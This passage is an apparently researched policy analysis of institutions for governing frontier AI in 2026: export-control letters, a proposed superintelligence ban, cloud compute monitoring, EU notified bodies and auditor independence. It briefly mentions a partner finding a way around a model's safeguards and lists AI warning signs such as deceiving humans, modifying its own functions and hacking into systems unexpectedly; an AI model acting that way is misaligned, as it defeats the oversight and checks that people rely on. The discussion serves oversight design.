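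The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around the model's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them too. It warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry (quoted in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

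On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and had told the government who they were.

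Parts of the legal basis for the letters are doubtful. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department relied partly on its power over emerging technologies and partly on rules about foreign military intelligence. But in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. The US House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the first letter.

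Two people told CNBC that by July the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The same report says the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Later that month, Hess reported that the voluntary framework was nearly complete but that people still doubted whether it was really voluntary (*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026). In October the government still hadn't published the framework, and Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

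That description seems fair for a company that expects another letter if it refuses. But an ordinary licensing law would usually set a standard and a deadline, and let companies appeal. A Center for Democracy and Technology representative told CIO Dive that the order shouldn't become a way to punish companies for political reasons. That worry is understandable in Anthropic's case, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a procedure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar just before the first letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism.

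The Commerce Department could block Fable without an AI regulator's staff or a published test. A government therefore doesn't need much of an institution to block releases, but it does need one to judge which ones it should block.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would create a new department to grant formal permits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most areas or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which its summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

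The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had written clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, which amounts to a licence to operate. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill therefore combines company licensing with release approval.

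The charter applies to companies, but a property of the systems they train triggers the requirement. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to compute thresholds would apply to this trigger, although Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could adjust the definition as technology changed. He adds that companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

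*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, says the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also enforce a ban on systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons. Chatbots can already write a convincing lie when a user asks for one, so the department would have to decide how much ability to deceive is too much. An advisory board of experts would help, but it would have no agreed test to apply.

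People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", and Wilkins reports that employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. With penalties this severe, companies would need to know in advance whether a system counted as advanced or superintelligent.

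When its sponsors introduced the bill, it was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). By November, Democrats were preparing to take control, and Wilkins reported that the bill was gaining support but that more moderate Democrats might not back it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that it wanted a more measured approach.

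Even if Congress passed the bill, the length of the pause would depend on how quickly the department could hire. The department would have far more to do than the small unit that supervises models at the EU's AI Office. A president or Congress that wanted a longer pause could slow appointments or withhold money, and companies that had done nothing wrong would have to wait.

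## If computing power is regulated, what must cloud providers do?

A government that licenses or bans certain training runs still has to find the developers who ignore the rules. The company that supplies their chips is often best placed to notice them, so a law on computing power can give that company duties too. Most of these duties would fall on cloud providers.

### Why computing power can be regulated

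Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why computing power is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or trained models. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. The owner of a physical chip can stop others from using it. Computing operations are easy to measure and report. A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips.

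A provider can estimate how much computing a customer could have used for training. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations after 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. Very few customers rent that many chips for five months, and the provider could find them in its invoices.

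*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme of oversight based on this fact. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and sometimes enforce the rules. The scheme would support regulation of developers, not replace it. Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some people, and banks look for signs of money laundering.

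Cloud providers are useful to regulators because each large provider serves several AI companies and already holds much of the information regulators need. The drawback is that a private company has to watch its own customers for the state.

### Five possible duties

A provider's most basic duty would be to identify its customers. It already has their names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, but customers can fake many of these. For the largest rentals, Heim and colleagues suggest the kind of check banks make on high-risk clients, which can include tracing the people who ultimately own a company. Such a check would be reasonable for a customer spending $100 million but excessive for a student renting one chip for an evening.

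A law could also require providers to record how many chips each customer used and for how long. Providers mostly do this already for billing, so the law would mainly specify which records they must keep and who may see them. If a model caused serious harm and its developer had kept poor records, investigators could use the provider's records to trace where the model came from.

A duty to report large training runs goes further, because the provider has to tell the government about them without being asked. The government could then compare the provider's report with the developer's. If a developer said it had trained several small models and no large one, the provider could check whether the developer's use of the chips fitted that account.

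Providers also help protect models from theft. They guard the buildings, update the hardware and keep customers' systems apart, while customers manage their own staff, passwords and access rules. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a government-backed hacking group. A law could set a higher security standard for data centres that can train frontier models, as US law already does for those that handle health or defence data.

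Finally, a provider might have to refuse or limit service. It could withhold chips until a developer proved it had notified the government or obtained a licence, or slow down a suspicious job during an investigation. Closing an account is technically easy, but blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider can't normally see which model a customer is running.

Refusing service is also the duty most likely to hurt an innocent customer. Heim and colleagues want to keep it separate from verification, partly because a provider may have to act on information from someone else, such as the police. Another reason to separate them is that the customer can appeal if a public authority decides what to do about anything suspicious the provider finds.

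### What a provider can and can't see

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers collect this | Partly, with the same drawback |
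| The customer's code and data | No, by design | The provider doesn't normally look |

The number of chips and the hours of use limit how much computation a customer can have used to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, 20,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in 58 days. The 145-day example assumes they run at 40% of that speed. A provider can safely ignore a customer who has had the chips for two weeks. After three months, it would have to measure how much computation the chips had performed and find out whether all of it was for the same model.

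Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to be recognisable because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little contact with the internet. They cited research in which software learned to use hardware data to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But they warned that real data centres are messier than the research conditions, and that a 5% error rate may be too high.

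Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs. Detection software that is wrong 5% of the time would probably flag 9 or 10 of those, but also about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be false. The provider would therefore need to ask customers what they were doing and follow up the doubtful cases before it reported anyone.

Even a perfect classifier wouldn't reveal a model's purpose or capabilities. Two developers could rent the same chips for the same five months, receive identical bills, and train models of the same size, yet one model could be much better at finding software vulnerabilities. The provider can tell a regulator which training runs to investigate, but somebody else has to test the models.

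Providers could learn more by reading customers' code and data, but Heim and colleagues consider this unacceptable. They prefer "confidential computing", in which a sealed part of the chip lets a customer prove one fact about its work, such as having run a certain safety test, without revealing the rest. Some chips already have the necessary hardware, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested the method for this purpose.

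### The proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to imposing some of these duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required cloud providers to report when a foreigner used their services to train a frontier model. It also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The 20,000 chips in the example would not reach that threshold, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged that it would miss some facilities able to train frontier models.

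On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule on cloud providers' foreign customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would generally have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report large AI training runs. The commerce secretary could have exempted some providers and restricted customers from certain jurisdictions. The draft also carried out a 2021 order about malicious hacking.

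The proposal was both too broad and too narrow for supervising frontier AI. It covered a foreign customer who rented a small server for a website, but not an American company that trained the most powerful model in the world. The executive order required American developers to report their own training runs, and Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check those reports too. They also pointed out that the government could cut off foreign customers only where there was a pattern of malicious hacking, not because it feared that someone might misuse a model in future.

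The trade group i2Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud companies, also argued that the proposal's definition of a cloud product had no coherent scope, and that companies couldn't tell what a "risk-based" identity check involved. It said the proposal didn't account for who actually has access to customer information. For example, if a reseller rents servers from a large provider and rents them out to its own clients, the large provider may not know who those clients are.

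President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as unfinished, based on a copy from that March. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would allow providers to report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) says the sponsors worried that existing law stops providers from giving customer records to the government. The bill would have been much less necessary if the 2024 reporting duty had come into force.

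### The rule of November 2026

The US government has gone further when the customer is Chinese. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Commerce Department said that export controls didn't cover selling computing capacity through the cloud (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country.

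The January 2026 rule dealt with part of the problem by making Chinese buyers screen their remote users, although it also made licences to sell certain chips to China easier to get. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must identify the intended remote users in certain countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

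A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

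The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. This makes more sense given that the bureau also wants to stop these customers from running advanced models for military or intelligence purposes.

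Data-centre operators must do much of the compliance work, including finding out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. They must also add up the computing power they supply across linked data centres, because the threshold applies to the combined total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived needs a licence at that point. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

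The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. To apply this exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is doing with the chips, which is the hardest thing for it to see. It will probably have to rely on the customer's word, supported by whatever it can infer from the pattern of use.

American officials can't easily inspect a data centre in Malaysia, but they can threaten its supply of chips. Operators that miss the 90-day deadline may "face future export restrictions". Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they report monthly.

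The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, runs both this rule and the January one. Its staff already trace goods, investigate who owns companies and decide on licences, so the work suits them. They can enforce the rule without testing a model. But the bureau's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a bureau rule written by someone else.

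An export-control office is a less obvious choice if the danger comes from a domestic developer. An American company that trains a model in Virginia exports nothing, and the November rule wouldn't require its cloud provider to report a 145-day training run. A law that required such reports would need an office to receive them and a way to pass them to people who could examine the model.

### Cloud providers under financial supervision

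Financial supervisors also oversee cloud providers, because banks run payments and customer accounts on a few large clouds, and a failure at one could disrupt many banks at once.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead supervisor. The lead supervisor can demand information, inspect premises, recommend changes, and impose daily penalties on a supplier that doesn't cooperate with its investigations. It can't force a supplier to follow its recommendations, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using that supplier.

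Britain's regime for critical third parties has a similar purpose, and the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators oversee it.

If a cloud failure shut down the bank's loan assistant for two days, the financial supervisors would want to know why it happened, how the provider recovered and whether the bank had a backup. They would have no particular reason to ask whether another customer in the same building was training a dangerous model. A provider that rents chips only to AI developers might not serve any banks, and then these rules probably wouldn't apply to it.

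The same cloud company can therefore answer to an export-control office about its Chinese customers and to financial supervisors about its reliability. This is a problem for the strong claim that the regulated object determines the institution. Access to chips and the services that banks depend on could be counted as different regulated objects, but the distinction between them rests mainly on the harm that each law is meant to prevent.

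### When there is no independent provider

Some frontier developers, such as Google and Meta, use their own data centres instead of renting chips, so no outside company bills them for computing power. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing power that a company uses internally. This would close the legal gap, but the developer would be reporting on itself, and the government would lose the independent check. The government could partly make up for this by comparing the developer's reports with its chip suppliers' sales records.

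Other developers have a provider that is also an investor. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. A provider that reports such a customer, or cuts it off, may lose both revenue and the value of its investment. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might instead be tempted to ask more questions about a rival's training run than the law requires. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition because it covers so few companies. A law could reduce both problems by specifying exactly which facts the provider must report.

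A developer could also split its work between providers. If it rents 20,000 chips from one company for 73 days and then moves the half-trained model to another for the next 73, each provider sees about 5 × 10^25 operations, so neither would report a run above 10^26. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should track the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total, and all report in a standard form. Somebody then has to combine the reports, which no single provider can do, though it wouldn't take a large agency.

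### Privacy, foreign clouds and cheaper training

Privacy is less of an obstacle to monitoring frontier training than to monitoring cloud computing in general, because the customers are large companies and data protection law mostly protects individuals. But companies have trade secrets, and detailed data about chip activity could reveal some of them. Foreign governments and businesses may also hesitate to use American cloud providers if the providers have to report on them to the US government.

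Those customers could move to a provider in a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. Even without an international agreement, the November rule reaches foreign data centres, but only because their operators want American chips. It would have much less force against operators who could buy good enough chips elsewhere.

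Better algorithms could weaken the scheme even if every provider cooperates. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a provider that reported only runs above that threshold could miss some of the most capable models. If the government cut the threshold to 10^25, the 20,000 chips would reach it in about two weeks, and a customer with 2,000 chips would reach it in 145 days. Providers would then have to investigate many more customers, and the government would receive more reports about unremarkable models.

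## When do auditors and certifiers need an accrediting body?

Some private firms test products, inspect companies or review safety plans for a living, and the company being checked usually pays them. If a law relies on their findings, the government needs fewer inspectors of its own. But a lax auditor could then let a dangerous product through with the state's apparent approval, so somebody has to decide which firms may do the checking and remove those that do it badly.

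The usual way to check auditors is accreditation, in which an authority examines their staff, methods and independence. EU law adds a second step, designation, which gives them the legal power to issue certificates.

### How the EU checks high-risk AI products

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the legal requirements before selling it. Many providers can do this alone through "internal control", in which they review their own quality management, documentation and design process and declare that the system complies. Others need a notified body. The amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), separates the two groups as follows.

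| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards, and otherwise a notified body |
| AI for hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, the courts and other listed areas | The provider alone |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

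The bank's loan assistant is in the second row. No notified body would examine it, so there would be no assessor to accredit. Official summaries can give a different impression. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, for example, writes that notified bodies must be involved if a system is high-risk.

If the law on a product lets the manufacturer rely on recognised standards instead of an outside assessor, the manufacturer keeps that option even when the product contains AI, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

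A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its country. The authority checks that the firm has liability insurance, enough staff with AI experience, and no stake in the systems it will assess. It must also be independent of each system's provider and the provider's competitors, and it can't do consultancy work that might conflict with its judgement.

The notifying authority can leave this examination to the national accreditation body, which already vets laboratories and certifiers in other industries. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. Accreditation is therefore optional for a notified body, but it shortens the objection period.

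Somebody also has to check the accreditation bodies. EU law allows each country only one, bars it from making a profit, and requires its counterparts in other countries to review its work. These bodies are public or publicly recognised, and no higher body checks them.

If a notified body stops meeting the requirements, the notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and must require the body to cancel any certificates it should not have issued. If the notifying authority fails to act, the Commission can step in. Other certificates can remain valid for nine months after a withdrawal if a national authority confirms there is no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems they cover.

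Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, also replace the notified body when the police, migration authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system. The Commission is responsible for pre-sale assessments of systems that the AI Office supervises, if those systems need an outside check. In both cases a public authority does the assessing, so there is no private assessor to accredit.

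In Cyprus, artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, the same commissioner designates notified bodies (the certifiers) and supervises products on the market. That saves staff, but if a certified product turns out to be dangerous, the commissioner may have to expose their own mistake in approving the certifier.

### Few assessors and later deadlines

The EU has written the rules for this system faster than it has set up the institutions. Standard Intelligence's *notified bodies*, a guide from a compliance vendor, says that member states had designated only "a small number" of bodies under the Act by early 2026, but gives no exact count. Several countries had no notifying authority yet.

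The European Union cites delays in standards and national assessment arrangements as reasons for amending the AI Act. National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus gave providers of stand-alone high-risk systems 16 more months to comply, until December 2027. Providers of AI inside products covered by EU safety law got one more year, until August 2028.

The two delays make each other worse. A company that sells facial recognition can assess its own product only if it has applied recognised standards. Until those standards exist, it needs a notified body, which adds work for assessors who are already in short supply. Substantial changes to a system add more work because the Act requires a new assessment, unless the system keeps learning after sale and the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment.

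The Omnibus is meant to increase the supply of assessors by using bodies that already check other products. A body that certifies medical devices can submit a single application under both the medical devices law and the AI Act, if the medical devices law provides for this. Under certain conditions, it can also assess AI in those devices for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation under the AI Act. It must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in medical devices begin. The temporary power will therefore mostly help manufacturers who want an early assessment. If many bodies apply near the deadline, authorities may still be examining their applications when the duties start.

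### Breast implants and the backlog that followed

Europe has relied on notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s, and they have sometimes failed badly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system and repeatedly inspected its factory, but the company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French authorities stopped sales in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants.

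In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records unless something suggested that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland had therefore been able to follow the procedure for years without discovering what was in the implants.

Manufacturers could also look for a lenient assessor. In 2012 undercover reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with flaws like those of a model that had been withdrawn from sale. They found a notified body willing to approve it. The AI Act also generally lets a provider that needs a notified body choose any of them.

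The EU responded with stricter rules for medical devices. Notified bodies now have to make unannounced inspections, and all of them had to apply for designation again. About 80 had been operating around the time of the scandal, but only about 20 had a new designation when the rules took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new law, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then gave manufacturers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to switch, depending on the device's risk, because hospitals might otherwise have lost products they needed.

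Weak accreditation let poor assessors stay in business, but when accreditation became stricter, there were too few assessors for the work. A legislature can reduce this shortage by designating assessors well before the duties begin. It can also limit the number of products that need them, as the AI Act does by letting most stand-alone systems use internal control, but then nobody outside the company checks those systems before sale.

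### Licensed private regulators for frontier developers

Frontier developers have no equivalent of a notified body. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed creating one through "regulatory markets". As Hadfield describes the plan, the government would first set an outcome, such as that a model not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. It would then license several private regulators, which would work out what tests and controls a developer needs to achieve that outcome. Each developer would have to sign up with one of these regulators, and would be in good standing with the government as long as it satisfied that regulator.

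Developers already hire outside experts to test their models, but no authority can take away those experts' right to do the work. Under regulatory markets, the government could suspend or revoke the licence of a private regulator whose methods didn't achieve the required outcome. This threat is credible when there are several regulators, because developers could switch to another.

Competition is the main difference between Hadfield's regulators and FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that Thomas takes as a model. FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield cites critics who say it has become too much like a government agency. She expects competing regulators to attract investors and develop better ways to test AI, perhaps using AI.

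But a private regulator can also compete by being lenient. Hadfield accepts that it would have a commercial reason to keep its requirements cheap and light. She replies that the regulator would lose all its business if the government found that it had failed, and that capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator.

That reply depends on the government noticing the failure. If a private regulator were too lenient with self-driving cars, its clients would have more accidents, and the government could count them. If it were too lenient about biological weapons, the government might have nothing to count until an attack took place. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let it do without.

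Frontier AI may also have too few companies for a healthy market in private regulation. Suppose 8 developers share 4 regulators. Each regulator has 2 clients on average and could lose half its income if it refused to pass one of them. A firm that audits hiring software for 200 employers would lose 0.5% of its income if one employer left. Hadfield says a regulatory market needs enough business in each field to support competition. A market for checking uses of AI could probably meet that condition more easily than one for checking frontier models.

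California considered a related scheme in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its certificate as a defence. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee that year.

Advocates now usually call such bodies independent verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a US group that promotes them, describes the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for their work.

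SB 813 would have given developers a reason to take part without requiring them to. If a lenient body had certified a dangerous model, the public would have faced the danger, and anyone injured by the model might also have found it harder to win compensation because of the certificate. The attorney general's office would have needed people who could tell a good certifier from a bad one, even though the certifiers would have done the testing.

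### The White House accord

American developers have since agreed to hire auditors without a law requiring them to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (listed under SpaceX in later announcements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they hack into systems unexpectedly. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent external "auditor or evaluator" should assess it too. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any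 problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each should hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed that by 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held its first board committee meeting on the accord. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

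Under these dates, each company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will use, which the company itself will write. The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, but according to the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm could assess the controls in a yearly visit, while monitoring suggests a permanent presence.

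The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. For example, an auditor might approve controls it helped design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the omissions she describes are real.

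Specifying the right qualifications would be difficult. Desai says technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither group can automatically do the other's work. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties to the developer, explain their methods, and have independent experts review their work. She also describes how an association of accountants and an AI certification company combine the two skills in a joint service that retests AI agents every three months.

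### Who pays the auditor?

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. The best evidence about that arrangement comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state regulator had to approve auditors, so the system already had accreditation.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. They chose 233 at random for a new auditing system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, who got a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

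Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Duflo and colleagues had not changed the pollution limits or the penalties, so the plants most likely cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

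The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. AI auditors may also differ from those in Gujarat, since a large firm with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a false report than a small local one. But the result is a strong reason not to rely on accreditation alone, because approved auditors had produced the false readings.

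A government could copy most of this design for frontier AI. Eight developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A technician can return to the same chimney, but a second evaluator would need the same version of the model, the same tools, and enough attempts to detect a rare failure. The accrediting body would have to require developers to preserve the model and tools, give a second evaluator access to them, and allow that many attempts.

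### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its certification work to aircraft manufacturers. Selected Boeing employees examine parts of a design and make findings on the FAA's behalf, although Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA authorises and oversees the arrangement.

Boeing's 737 MAX was certified under this system. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change when they certified the plane.

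A US House committee listed conflicts of interest among the causes in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported potential "undue pressure". The FAA office that oversaw these employees had just over 40 staff for about 1,500 of them.

Delegation was only one cause of the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and Boeing withheld information that would have mattered to any certifier. But the FAA had given Boeing's findings legal force without having enough staff to check them or a reliable way to hear from employees under pressure. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who would act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

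An outside auditor would be more independent than Boeing's employees were. But it would still depend on the AI developer for information, and the developer could change its model after the audit, as Boeing changed MCAS. An accrediting body would therefore need to know which version the auditor examined and what the developer had changed since.

### How the United States supervises financial auditors

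Listed companies in the United States also choose and pay their own auditors. Until 2002 the accounting profession mostly policed itself, with firms reviewing each other's work. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services.

Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and requiring accounting firms to register with it before they could audit listed companies. The board could set auditing standards, inspect firms' work, and fine or ban firms that broke the rules. It would inspect the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission would appoint the board's members and approve its budget and rules.

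The law also addressed auditors' incentives, though companies still pay their own auditors. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave independent members of each company's board the power to hire and fire its auditor. Listed companies and stockbrokers fund the PCAOB through a fee, so its income doesn't depend on the audit firms it inspects.

Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Some countries, including China at the time, did not let the board inspect auditors on their territory. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses and to warn that a company might not survive. The study was not a randomized experiment, so the countries that refused inspections may have differed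 in other ways.

The inspections also keep finding poor work. In 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, the PCAOB concluded that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board selects many audits because they are risky, so the average audit is probably better. But these firms often fell short even though they had registered, knew the standards and expected inspections.

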